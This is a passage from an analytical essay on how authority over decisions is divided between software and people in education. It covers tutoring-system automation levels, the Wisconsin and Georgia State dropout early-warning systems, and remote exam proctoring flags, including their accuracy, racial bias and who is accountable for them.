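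For Leo, this second direction matters most when no alert comes. If his teacher sees him copying, she needs a way to mark those answers as unreliable. Otherwise, even if she helps him for five minutes, the program will keep choosing his work from a false estimate. She can also act when the program can't, because it waits for him to submit a step, while she can see that he has been staring at a half-typed equation for two minutes.

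Holstein and his co-authors allow that a teacher may be wrong to override the program. An override may fit the lesson better to the school's curriculum, or it may only get a slow pupil through the chapter. They suggest that software might help teachers reconsider goals that conflict with good practice, and that teachers should be able to set the software's goals. These suggestions can conflict. If the program is designed for mastery and the teacher wants to finish by Thursday, someone has to make the final decision, and the paper offers no rule for who that should be. They meant the framework as a map of possible designs, and in 2020 many of these, including most of the ways for teachers to help software, were proposals for future systems.

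### Who may start, stop or reverse a decision

The question of the last word is central to the Agency Allocation Framework, which Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning*, propose for learning systems with very large numbers of users. By agency they mean authority over decisions about learning. They ask researchers to work through five steps for one decision at a time:

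1. Specify the decision.
2. Identify who takes part in it, and who can initiate, veto or override it.
3. Describe how the system presents the options, including defaults, limits and the reasons it gives.
4. State what counts as evidence, what remains unobserved and who is accountable for errors.
5. Set the period over which to judge the consequences.

Borchers and his co-authors arrived at this after searching the proceedings of one conference, Learning at Scale, for papers on learners' agency. They found ten, some only loosely relevant (one studied how instructors ask each other for help in an online forum). Few of the ten set out a theory of agency, and none measured it in its own right. They acknowledge that a search of one conference can't show that education research as a whole has neglected the subject.

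The most useful of the ten is an experiment by Xie and colleagues with people learning to program in Python. One group had a lot of choice and information to guide it, another had the choice without the information, and a third had the information but little choice. Learners with more choice and information were more engaged and motivated but did not learn more, which the experimenters attributed to the burden of making the decisions. Letting pupils decide more therefore does not necessarily help them learn better.

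The framework's worked example is a learner who, like Leo, gets stuck in a tutoring program and has to decide what to do next. On the screen, Leo can ask for a hint, try another step, wait or give up. He could also ask his teacher or open a textbook, but the program neither offers nor records these options. He requests the hint, but the program determines when hints are available and how many attempts he gets, and school policy may limit both. A prominent hint button, or a hint that appears automatically after repeated errors, pushes him towards accepting help. He keeps more of the decision if he has to ask for the hint.

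The log records how often Leo took hints, but not why. He may be clicking through them to reach the answer or using them well, or the program may be giving so much guidance that he has stopped thinking. Borchers and colleagues want researchers to state each plausible reading, how they could test it and who would be responsible if it were true. The reading also depends on the period studied. Within one exercise, the hints look like a success because Leo makes fewer errors and finishes. Over a year, he may have had less practice at judging when he needs help, and pupils who were already good at judging this may lose the least.

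Applied to the whole of Leo's lesson, the second step might produce the following table. The arrangement is invented.

| Decision | Who can initiate it | Who can veto it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which problem comes next | Program | Nobody | Teacher |
| Whether Leo gets a hint | Leo, or the program after three errors | Nobody | Nobody, once he has read it |
| Whether to call the teacher | Program, or Leo by raising his hand | Nobody | Teacher, by dismissing the alert |
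| Whether Leo starts a new topic | Program or teacher | Teacher | Teacher |

This whole lesson would rate a 3 on Molenaar's scale. The table shows that Leo can start two of the four decisions and stop none of them, and that the teacher can veto only new topics. It also shows that Leo can raise his hand, which is a simple safeguard against missed alerts but works least well for a pupil who is embarrassed or doesn't realise that he is lost.

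The framework goes further towards accountability than the others because it requires researchers to name someone, though it doesn't specify whom. It also doesn't address how power and inequality affect whose agency a system supports, and nobody has yet shown that two researchers applying the five steps to the same program would fill them in similarly.

### The trouble with a single ladder

Molenaar's scale is much quicker to use than a table of vetoes. A head teacher can ask a salesperson "Is this a 2 or a 3?" and get an answer they both understand. Using the scale also leads her to ask whether anyone will still need to monitor the software, which a product demonstration may not cover.

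A program's level may not be very informative, because one number has to cover several tasks. Molenaar puts Snappet's choice of problems at level 2 and its dashboards at level 1. Snappet also gives feedback and determines when a pupil moves to a new topic. Cognitive Tutor does much the same, yet she places it at level 3. The reason may be that Cognitive Tutor comments on each step of a pupil's working, but this makes the feedback more detailed without changing who can stop it. She also puts Mindspark, an Indian program that diagnoses pupils' misconceptions, at level 3, but she mentions no alert to a teacher in her summary of it, although level 3 depends on that alert to be safe.

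Molenaar does not treat full automation as the goal, although ranking the levels also suggests that it is. She writes that it may never be appropriate in education or medicine, and she doubts that even cars will achieve it on all roads. She does concede some points to supporters of automation. In 1984 Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with an expert personal tutor outperformed a conventional class by two standard deviations, which would put the average tutored pupil ahead of 98 per cent of the class. Kurt VanLehn's later analysis reduced the advantage to about 0.75 standard deviations, but also found that well-made tutoring software could match human tutors in narrowly defined subjects. Molenaar bases her objection on education's aims well beyond such subjects rather than on any weakness of software at teaching algebra. She also holds that teachers are responsible for their pupils' well-being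 and need technology that lets them fulfil that responsibility.

That seems a good reason to stop short of level 5. It less clearly rules out level 4 for an hour of algebra a day, and Molenaar doesn't say that it does. She also sometimes writes as if more automation were the goal. She hopes that partnerships between companies, researchers and schools will "advance on the levels of automation in education", and describes better detection and diagnosis as steps towards higher levels. But a better diagnosis could just as well go to a teacher at level 1, as she points out when discussing dashboards.

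### Generative AI tutors

Molenaar's levels describe a teacher who starts with control and chooses how much to hand over. They describe the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT poorly, because pupils can use them without asking her. *Transitioning from general-purpose to educational-oriented Generative AI*, a chapter by Topali, Ortega-Arranz and Molenaar in the OECD's 2026 *Digital Education Outlook*, applies the scale to these tools. At level 1, a chatbot suggests examples that the teacher may use in her lesson. At level 2, it shows her pupils a list of the errors they commonly make, and she builds a class discussion on the list. The chapter places Synthesis Tutor near the top of the scale, because it generates content, feedback and assessments for each pupil with no teacher expected to step in.

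The original scale is limited, according to the chapter, because it covers what happens during teaching but not how teachers plan and revise their lessons. Before an essay exercise, for example, a teacher might set the software to comment on argument rather than grammar, and choose how detailed the comments are and when pupils get them. The software then comments on every draft by itself. This counts as high automation on the original scale, even though the teacher made many of the decisions. The chapter therefore adds a second dimension, how much say the teacher has in designing and setting up the tool, and treats it as separate from how automated the tool is in class. A tool that automates very little may still leave the teacher no say if the supplier has fixed every setting.

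Letting the teacher set the criteria beforehand is a real improvement, but it can't replace a handover during the lesson. However carefully she set them, she won't know that a pupil has misread his feedback unless she looks or something alerts her. Choosing the settings also makes her responsible for more. If she decides when alerts appear, a parent can reasonably ask her why one came late.

The teachers in the study disagreed about what the software should do when a pupil overused the chatbot. Some preferred an automatic reaction, some an alert, and others didn't mind. The researchers interviewed ten secondary teachers and twelve Dutch pupils, held a focus group with nine teachers, and then tried out a rough prototype with eight teachers. Seven of the eight thought it would give them useful insight into pupils' progress, and five thought it would increase their control, while four worried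 about extra complexity or work. All the pupil data in the prototype were fictional, so although the chapter provides evidence about what teachers want, it doesn't show whether they would notice an alert in a full classroom.

Other systems aim at the same balance. The OECD's *Event Agenda* (2026) for a meeting in March 2026 lists Socratic Playground, a tutor that questions pupils in dialogue at any hour, and Jeepy TA, a teaching assistant meant to improve feedback "while maintaining teacher oversight and agency". That phrase describes the aim, but a teacher would still need to know which of the system's actions she can see and stop.

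Nine of the twelve pupils in the Dutch interviews used chatbots at home, with much less supervision, to prepare assignments. Seven described them as a kind of "24-hour teacher", and three said they copied and pasted the output. The OECD (2026) reports several studies in which students with general-purpose chatbots produced better work than their peers, but lost that advantage or did worse in exams without the chatbot. If Leo does his equations with a chatbot open in another window, his answers will be right, his estimate will pass 95 per cent and his teacher will get no alert before the exam.

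## Dropout alerts at Georgia State University and in Wisconsin schools

Early-warning systems estimate which students are likely to fail or drop out and alert staff, who then have months or years to respond, whereas a teacher who gets an alert during a lesson may have only minutes. Georgia State University and the state of Wisconsin each used such a system and left the response to staff. The university's advisers held about ten meetings per student and logged what they did. In Wisconsin, nobody systematically recorded what schools did, so researchers later had to examine graduation rates for signs that schools had helped students.

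### How past records become an alert

The simplest early-warning system is a rule, such as "send an alert when a student's grade average falls below 2.0". *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) contrasts rules like this with machine learning, where software works out from old records which facts about students tended to come before a bad outcome. Machine learning can pick up patterns that school leaders have missed, but it needs records of many past students, so a small district may have to borrow records from other districts.

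Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used machine learning. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, describe how it produced a warning about a pupil in eighth grade, at about age 13:

1. The software took earlier eighth-graders who had since had time to finish high school. For the school year 2020–21, these were the eighth-graders of 2011–12 to 2015–16.
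2. It compared what the state knew about them in eighth grade with whether they graduated on time. According to software notes from the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, it tried out dozens of prediction methods and kept the one that performed best.
3. It applied that method to the current eighth-graders and gave each a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of graduating within four years of starting high school.
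4. It added and subtracted a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and compared the resulting range with a cut-off of 78.5. If the whole range fell below the cut-off, the pupil's label was "high risk". If the whole range lay above it, the label was "low risk", and otherwise "moderate risk".

A pupil who scored 74 was therefore high risk, one who scored 77 was moderate and one who scored 83 was low. The department chose the cut-off of 78.5 early on to balance the number of pupils in each category, not because anything about a pupil changes at that score. The choice was therefore partly a decision about how many warnings schools should get. The method also relies on today's pupils being similar to those of five to nine years ago.

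### The trial at Georgia State

Georgia State was one of eleven institutions in a randomised trial of an advising programme called MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success). *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme worked there. The trial at Georgia State included 1,037 students who entered in 2016, with 520 randomly assigned to specially trained MAAPS advisers and 517 to the university's standard advisers.

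The MAAPS advisers could see each student's "predicted support level", a risk rating in a commercial platform called Navigate, but students could not. The university keeps race and ethnicity out of its early-warning systems. Advisers regularly reviewed each student's degree plan and intervened when the plan or an alert indicated a problem. They might tell a student to change her timetable, talk to an instructor or see a careers counsellor.

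After four years, the MAAPS students' grade average was 0.16 points higher than the control group's, and they had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was higher by 7 per cent. All three differences were statistically significant. These figures come from evaluations by the research organisation Ithaka S+R, which Schechtman and colleagues summarise.

None of the other ten institutions showed significant gains. Some struggled to give students a main adviser from a central office, and many couldn't keep caseloads low because advisers left. Those are plausible reasons for the difference, but it could also be luck. If a programme had no effect and eleven institutions each tested it at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one would find a significant gain on a given outcome would be about one in four. Georgia State's gains on three outcomes make luck less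 likely, though grades, credits and graduation tend to rise together.

Even if the gains are real, the trial can't show how much the algorithm contributed, because MAAPS students got alerts, regular plan reviews, specially trained advisers and much more of an adviser's time all at once. Georgia State had already cut its caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300, and a MAAPS adviser had only about 150. The trial didn't include a third group with the same advisers and caseloads but no alerts, which would have separated the software's effect from the rest.

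### What the advisers added

Schechtman and colleagues instead studied what advisers did within the MAAPS group. Five advisers, three of them active at any one time, logged 5,269 meetings over four years. They ticked actions on a list of 20 for each meeting and also wrote 1,888 comments.

The researchers wanted to know whether advisers used information that an algorithm working from student records would lack. They call an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's result, the adviser chose it because of such information, and that information is why it works so well for that student. For example, one student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. The same timetable might not help a student who can walk across campus.

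Their statistical test starts by pairing students who look almost identical on paper, with similar school grades, test scores and family finances. Suppose an adviser tells one student in a pair to correct her timetable and doesn't tell the other. If advisers act only on what is in the records, and the advice has no effect, it shouldn't matter which of the two got it. The test therefore swaps the recorded actions within pairs at random, many times over, and checks whether the real records link actions to results more closely than the shuffled ones do. In symbols, it tests whether

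A ⊥ Y | X,

which means that once the student's records X are known, the adviser's action A carries no further information about the outcome Y.

Five of the 20 types of action failed this test of independence, as expected if advisers targeted them expertly. Students whose advisers worked on a degree plan with them were more likely to earn a high average that term, and students who got a recommended timetable were more likely to return the next term. The other three types, which were associated with lower grades, were telling students to make an appointment, to correct their timetable, or that they were falling behind on their degree. The five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the cleaned data, so the researchers estimate that two in three actions were plausibly expertly targeted.

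The word "plausibly" matters because expert targeting would normally produce a link between action and result, but other things would too. For example, students who come in to discuss next term's timetable are probably planning to come back, whatever the adviser recommends. The researchers also prove that data on records, actions and results can never show on their own whether targeting is expert, because two different causal explanations can produce the same data. A link between action and result is therefore necessary for expert targeting but not sufficient.

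The comments help explain why three of the actions went with lower grades. It is much more likely that the advisers had spotted students in trouble than that their advice did harm. When advisers gave a reason for telling a student to make an appointment, 109 of the 166 reasons were low engagement, such as a missed meeting. Other comments mention a student with no permanent home and one who was at college mainly because of pressure from his or her father.

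Counting every use of the five actions probably inflates the estimate of two in three, because advisers recommended a timetable to most students by default, and many of those recommendations may have been routine. The test also used only what the university knew about students when they enrolled, and the researchers had no access to the actual risk ratings. It could therefore credit an adviser who reacted to poor first-term marks with using information that the software might also have had. Still, the comments make it hard to believe that the advisers were simply passing on the software's ratings.

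### Wisconsin's warnings

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. REL Midwest's *Making Connections The State Role in EWS* (2015) reports that it covered 225,000 pupils in grades 6 to 9 at about 1,000 schools. The software used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, race, gender and family income, and facts about the school, such as its size.

The department put the results on a website where school administrators could look them up. The main users were high-school counsellors, who mostly used the labels to sort pupils about to start ninth grade. The department recommended that schools deal with high-risk pupils first but did not require it. The aim, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, was to improve schools' chances of stepping in before a pupil dropped out. Between 2018 and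 2021, about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, so in the remaining third a pupil could have a high-risk label that nobody at her school had seen.

Neither research team uses Danaher's grid, but their descriptions support a code of [2,2,1,1] for Georgia State and [4,4,1,2] for Wisconsin.

| Task | Georgia State | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 2: software holds the records; advisers learn more by talking to students | 4: software draws on records the state already holds |
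| Processing | 2: software rates the student; the adviser works out what is wrong and what might help | 4: software produces the score and label, and no one reviews them first |
| Acting | 1: advisers meet and advise students | 1: school staff decide whether to do anything, and do it |
| Learning | 1: staff and outside researchers study the results | 2: software refits its formula every year; officials set the cut-off and control the system |

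Two of these numbers are open to dispute. Georgia State's platform may have updated its own formula, which would change the last 1 to a 2, but details of the model are not available. Wisconsin's 4 applies to what the state sent out, but a counsellor who weighed the label against what she knew of a pupil shared in the processing, so a 2 would fit her school better.

The score of 1 for acting hides the biggest difference between the two systems, because it means only that any action was up to people. It would still be 1 if they did nothing. The learning was limited too. DEWS got new evidence each year about which Wisconsin pupils graduated, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did for them. DEWS could therefore get better at predicting who would drop out without anyone learning what prevented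 it.

### How accurate the warnings were

DEWS was good at ranking pupils. If you took one pupil who graduated on time and one who didn't, the on-time graduate had the higher score about 80 per cent of the time. Almost 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 per cent of high-risk pupils.

Most pupils with a high-risk label graduated anyway. Those labels were not necessarily all wrong, since some pupils may have graduated because someone read the warning and helped them. But the scores overestimated the risk overall, and a counsellor who took them literally would have expected far fewer pupils to graduate than did.

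The system also missed many pupils. In a typical group of 1,000, about 110 were labelled high-risk, 60 moderate-risk and 830 low-risk. Based on the graduation rate for each label, roughly 33 high-risk pupils, 10 moderate-risk pupils and 25 low-risk pupils didn't finish on time. More than a third of the pupils who needed help were therefore labelled low-risk, the group schools had least reason to check.

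### The effect of a high-risk label

To test whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. These people should be alike in everything except how the cut-off classifies them, whereas high-risk pupils as a group were already in more trouble than everyone else. With a 3-point margin, the line between high and moderate risk falls at a score of about 75.5. A pupil with 75 and a pupil with 76 have almost the same prospects, but only the first is at the top of the counsellor's list. If being on the list brings help, pupils just below the line should graduate slightly more often than expected from their scores.

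In symbols, the quantity they estimated is

τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5],

where u is the score plus the margin, and Y is 1 if the pupil graduates on time under that label and 0 if not. Using 1,888 pupils within a point of the line, they put τ at about 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12. The label may have helped a good deal or not at all. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of about 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7.

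An effect of 5 points would be large for a warning on a website. It is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The researchers looked only at districts that logged in at least once a year, so the result isn't weak simply because nobody opened the website. It may be weak because schools lacked the guidance and resources to act on the warnings and help students. The department had organised training and published advice, but it gave schools no firm instructions for acting on a score.

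However, the design measures only the difference that the label makes at the cutoff. Counsellors could also see the scores, and a sensible counsellor would treat a 75 and a 76 the same way. If she helped both pupils, the system would have worked, but the study would find no effect. The researchers also looked for any influence of the scores on graduation with a second method, and that too was inconclusive.

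Trials elsewhere have had modest results. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, and *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* reports that they also had fewer failed courses, but suspensions and low grade averages did not change. A year is too short to show an effect on graduation.

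### Warning about schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the state's data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average maths scores and local incomes. They used each model to identify the 11 per cent of pupils at greatest predicted risk, the same share that DEWS labelled high risk. Of the pupils identified by the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those identified by the school and district model.

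So the full model was better at finding pupils who would drop out, but the researchers argue that this hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If tutoring raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, then tutoring 1,000 pupils from either group produces about 50 extra graduates. Very few of these pupils are so sure to graduate that tutoring would be wasted.

This argument depends on the help working equally well in both groups, which the study didn't test. The researchers suggest that the group chosen by school might even benefit more, since its attendance and test scores were better and its pupils were closer to graduating. They may be right, but help with a specific problem, such as absence, requires knowing which pupils have it. The school-level model also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. In the test data, 10 per cent of pupils fell outside its high-risk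 group even though the full model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating.

The school-level approach still looks attractive for Wisconsin. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10 per cent of its dropouts, and smaller classes or better buildings can help a whole school without anyone labelling a child. The result depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts differ by income and race, and the researchers warn that it may not hold in a place like New York City.

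### False alarms and race

In April 2023 Todd Feathers reported in The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, that DEWS raised false alarms about Black and Hispanic pupils far more often than about White pupils. He had obtained the department's own analysis from 2021, which found a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils.

Perdomo and colleagues found a bias that seems to point the other way. Among pupils who in fact had an 80 per cent chance of graduating, White pupils had DEWS scores of around 35, while non-White pupils had scores of nearly 60. DEWS therefore underestimated the White pupils' chances by more, and a school that worked up from the lowest score would have reached those pupils first.

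Both findings can be true if the false-alarm rate means the share of eventual graduates whom the system had flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 50 of 1,000 White pupils and 400 of 1,000 Black pupils. Of those flagged, 40 White pupils and 240 Black pupils graduate, as do 910 unflagged White pupils and 560 unflagged Black pupils. Flagged White pupils are more likely to graduate than flagged Black pupils (80 per cent against 60), so the warnings exaggerate White pupils' risk more. But the system flagged only 4 per cent of White graduates, compared with 30 per cent of Black graduates.

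Which of these is worse depends on what follows a warning. If flagged pupils get a tutor, the greater injustice is that equally needy Black pupils wait longer for one, but if they get only a label, it is that so many Black pupils are labeled. Two Black students from the state wrote in The Markup's *We're Not Living a "Predicted" Life* (2023) that the words "high risk" don't motivate anyone to graduate, and that many students were surprised to learn the system existed.

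In September 2023 a spokesman for the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told The Markup that the department was studying its early-warning systems and considering changes (García Mathewson, 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*). The department then announced in a letter to districts that it was pausing DEWS and a similar system for college and career readiness because it wanted to explore tools that would meet the current needs of schools and students. The data disappeared from the website on 12 October 2023. In August 2026 the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* still described the system's future as under evaluation and advised districts to use their own data in the meantime.

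### The duty to act on a prediction

Prinsloo's duty of care requires a university to look for students in trouble. In *An elephant in the learning analytics room* (2017), he and Sharon Slade argue that a university that collects and analyses student data is also obliged to act on the results. This obligation follows from its task of teaching effectively and its duty to give students a fair chance of success, and it includes putting enough money and staff into the response. After the analysis, a university can no longer justify doing nothing by saying it didn't know a student was likely to fail.

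The usual reason is a shortage of staff, and Prinsloo and Slade accept that funding limits what a university can do. They also mention poor coordination between departments, and students who don't respond to offers of help. A counsellor with hundreds of pupils can't give each of them an hour a week, and it would be unfair to say she owes them that.

How far this excuses the institution depends partly on how many advisers would be needed. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11 per cent is about 7,150 high-risk pupils a year, or 28,600 across the four grades of high school. At Georgia State's ratio of 150 students per adviser, the state would need about 190 advisers, fewer than one for every two high schools. Nobody knows whether that kind of advising would work as well for younger pupils, and an adviser who drove between rural schools would see fewer of them. But a state could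 decide whether to pay for the advisers, while an individual counsellor could not.

A shortage of staff is also an awkward excuse when it was the reason for buying the software. For *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) interviewed 33 people at Centennial College, a public college in Ontario where McConvey works. They found that the college identified at-risk students with algorithms mainly to allocate scarce resources. Predictions can direct help to the students who need it most, which is a good reason to use them. But a college that knows it can help only 100 students has to decide, before it runs the software, what to do if more are flagged.

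Wisconsin could have flagged fewer pupils by lowering its cut-off until a place on the list guaranteed a meeting. This would have made the list more honest, but the state would still have had a duty to the pupils just above the cut-off, because it would still have had their scores.

The school-level approach comes closer to removing a pupil's individual claim. If the state knows only that a school has a low graduation rate, no pupil can complain that officials had a warning about her and ignored it. Instead, the school as a whole has a claim on the state for money. It may be right for the school to hold that claim, but a school is less likely than a worried parent to demand an answer about a particular child.

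Prinsloo and Slade's argument also gives institutions a motive to avoid making predictions, because they would then have none to act on. Prinsloo replies that a university must also defend a decision not to use data. Wisconsin's pause is a harder case. The state had a respectable reason for giving up the warnings, which carried a stigma and had no proven benefit, but pupils who were at risk before the pause in October were still at risk after it.

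A more basic problem is that a duty to act assumes that something will help. If the true effect of a high-risk label in Wisconsin was zero, schools may have been offering the wrong help, or too little of it. An institution's first duty to its students is then to find out what helps, which means recording what it tries.

### When a correct warning leads to nothing

A hypothetical Wisconsin pupil scores 55 at the end of eighth grade, which correctly marks her as at risk of dropping out. Her new high school has access to the score, but nobody contacts her, and she leaves two years later without a diploma. Her parents find out about the score and ask why nobody did anything.

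If accountability followed the task, the parents would go to the school's counsellor, because acting is scored 1 in the code [4,4,1,2]. She may have a good answer, such as that the district never logged in or that she had time for only 20 of her 60 high-risk pupils. The department can say that its prediction was accurate and that it told schools to start with the high-risk list. The district can say that the list was optional. All three answers could be true, and the parents would still have no explanation. When critics defended DEWS as the product of an unequal society, The Markup replied that such excuses create a loop in which "no one is directly accountable for harm".

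The district seems the best party to hold responsible first. It could see the scores, it decided how many counsellors to employ and how they spent their time, and parents can complain to it. If it had the warning and chose to use its counsellors' time elsewhere, it should be able to explain why. The counsellor should answer only for what she did with the time she had. The department has to answer for running a statewide warning system for eleven years without finding out what happened after the warnings.

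None of them can fairly be blamed for the lost diploma without evidence that help would have changed the result. They still owe the parents an explanation, and that requires records. In Wisconsin, the parents might find that a staff member had opened the list, but no state record would show whether anyone had then spoken to their daughter.

Jared Knowles, who built DEWS, co-wrote an early paper on this problem. *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) looked at how a state could pair its predictions with a system for monitoring what schools did about them. In a minimal version, a school would enter one line for every high-risk pupil, saying who had contacted her and what they had agreed, or why nobody had. For 60 pupils, that would take an hour or two of typing a year. Georgia State's advisers routinely kept such notes, including records of the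 phone calls they made when a student didn't turn up.

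## Cheating flags from exam proctoring and AI-text detectors

A cheating flag can lead to a student losing her mark, so universities and software companies usually say that the software only raises a suspicion and a person decides what to do about it. As they describe it, the procedure is [4,3,1,1]. The software collects the evidence unaided and rates it, and staff check the rating, decide whether to accuse and punish anyone, and revise the procedure when it goes wrong. Universities use this arrangement for remote proctoring, in which software watches students sit an exam at home, and for AI-text detectors, which estimate how much of an essay a chatbot wrote.

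### How proctoring software flags a session

*Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2020), by the American privacy group EPIC, lists the tools that five proctoring companies use. These tools include the student's webcam and microphone, a log of keystrokes, face recognition and AI analysis of the resulting data. The EU's AI Act has since classified exam monitoring as a high-risk use of AI.

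One of the five companies, Proctorio, sells a browser extension that turns such data into a score. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues describe the scoring in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*. The program measures behavior and surroundings, such as sound, head and eye movement, copying and pasting, and whether the student leaves the room. It also looks for abnormalities, where a student differs from the group average, for example by scrolling much more than the others. A "profile" gives each measure a weight and switches each abnormality on or off. The program then calculates a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a score of up to 35 is low and 60 or more is high.

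The teacher chooses the profile and can change it even after the exam, so people take part in the processing before anyone reviews a recording. In the researchers' test, none of the 40 recordings reached 60 under the default profile. When the researchers tripled the weight on sound and counted unusual sound levels as an abnormality, nine of the same recordings did.

In a letter to US senators, Proctorio (2021) said the flags are for its customers to review, so that they can "determine for themselves" whether a student followed the exam rules. That defence depends on how good the flags are and whether anyone reviews them.

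### Six students who cheated on purpose

Bergmans and her co-authors tested the flags at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, in an experiment published in 2021. Thirty computer science students volunteered, and the university paid them to take a mock exam on a first-year course they had already taken. The researchers asked six of them to cheat, preferably by technical means, and let them plan together. They asked five others to act nervous but not cheat, and the remaining 19 took the test as usual. Six staff members who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings.

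Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats. The staff caught one and also suspected one of the 24 honest students. The student they caught had shared her screen with a friend, who looked up the questions and gave her the answers over a voice call. Proctorio had locked her out several times when she tried to switch screens. Several others ran a virtual machine, a simulated second computer inside the first, and searched the web there. This gave their screens an odd resolution, which Proctorio detected, but it also detected odd resolutions for many honest students.

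The software raised no false alarms either, even about the nervous students, but the highest score, 51, went to a student who wasn't cheating. Another Dutch university, in Eindhoven, recommends that staff always review the top 20 per cent of scores, which would have included only one of the six cheats. The researchers then tried to design a profile for each cheat, knowing what he or she had done, but for three of the six they found no setting that would work.

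The test included only six cheaters, and software that caught 39 per cent of such cheaters would still miss all six about one time in twenty. Most students also know less about computers than these did and would have more to lose. But an earlier informal test at Twente had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect ordinary cheat sheets, so simpler ways of cheating might have worked just as well.

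The reviewers' reports are at least as important for the grid. They said that the camera showed nothing below a student's chest and that the room scans were often blurred. Watching whole recordings was so boring that they all ended up clicking through the moments the software had highlighted. A reviewer who does this can clear a student the software wrongly flagged, but is unlikely to find a cheater it missed. The human review behind the 3 for processing therefore protects against false alarms much better than against undetected cheating.

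Most of the students nevertheless believed that proctoring would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and her co-authors compare it to a placebo. They cite some evidence for this effect. In a study by Dendir and Maxwell, average scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20 per cent after the courses introduced proctoring, which suggests that students had been cheating before. Another study they cite found a much smaller drop and attributed it to anxiety.

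### When nobody reviews the flags

ProctorU, another of the five companies, used to sell a package in which software alone watched the exam. Inside Higher Ed reports that this was the company's cheapest package and that customers had to agree to have their instructors review the software's reports. In May 2021 ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling proctoring without trained human proctors. According to its data, institutions had reviewed only about 11 per cent of the sessions that the software flagged. It also cited a separate audit at the University of Iowa, where teaching staff had reviewed 14 per cent.

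The company sells human proctors, so these figures served its interests, but its explanation for them is believable. Reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 could take an instructor nine hours, even at less than four minutes per student. Many flags were also for trivial events, such as a student rubbing her eyes or a dog barking. Higher Ed Dive reports that under the new arrangement, one of the company's proctors and a second person must both confirm a suspicion before it reaches the instructor, who still makes the final decision.

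ProctorU's figures don't show what happened after the other 89 per cent of flags. Its chief executive spoke of "record-and-ignore" proctoring, which suggests that many flags had no effect. In that case, a student who cheated keeps her mark, and an honest student never learns that the software flagged her. Honest students are worse off when a flag takes effect without a review.

| Task | On paper: [4,3,1,1] | Flags take effect unreviewed: [4,4,4,1] |
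|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 4: software records the exam or reads the essay | 4: the same |
| Processing | 3: software scores the student; staff check the evidence | 4: the score stands |
| Acting | 1: staff decide whether to accuse and punish | 4: a high score triggers a letter, a withheld mark or a penalty |
| Learning | 1: staff change the procedure | 1: the same |

Acting can become a 4 even if a person sends every letter. If the rule is that every student who scores above 60 gets one, and an administrator works down the list, nobody has judged any student's case individually. The paperwork would still name the administrator as the person who decided, which puts them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

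The California bar exam shows how much can depend on reviewing flags before penalising anyone. EFF, an American digital-rights group, reports that the exam's proctoring company, ExamSoft, flagged more than a third of the candidates, over 3,000 people. Further review cleared 98 per cent of them and implicated only 47. If the flags had led to penalties without review, more than 60 candidates would have been penalised for each one the reviewers implicated.

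### Robin Pocornie and the webcam check

Proctorio says that its system flags suspicious behaviour "without making final decisions". That may be true of the suspicion score, but not of the check at the start of an exam. At Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, students in 2020–21 could not see the questions until the software had found a face in front of the webcam. It often failed to detect Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics. She got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and the software shut her out several times during exams, so that she had to log in again. She found that it recognised her when she shone an extra light on her face. No member of staff had decided to keep her out, so for this step acting was a 4 by design.

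Pocornie suspected that her skin colour was the cause and complained to the university, which denied it. With help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, she then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) notes that the institute's decisions are not binding and that it cannot impose fines or award damages. In Bovens's terms, the institute is a forum that can question and judge but can impose few consequences.

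She first had to present enough facts to make discrimination plausible, after which the university would have to prove that it had not discriminated. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains that she had no effective way to examine the software, and that the EU's Court of Justice allows people in that position to rely on general data. Research shows that face detection tends to work less well on people with darker skin. The university also agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble. In December 2022 the Institute found that these facts were enough, the first time anyone had met this requirement in a complaint about an algorithm.

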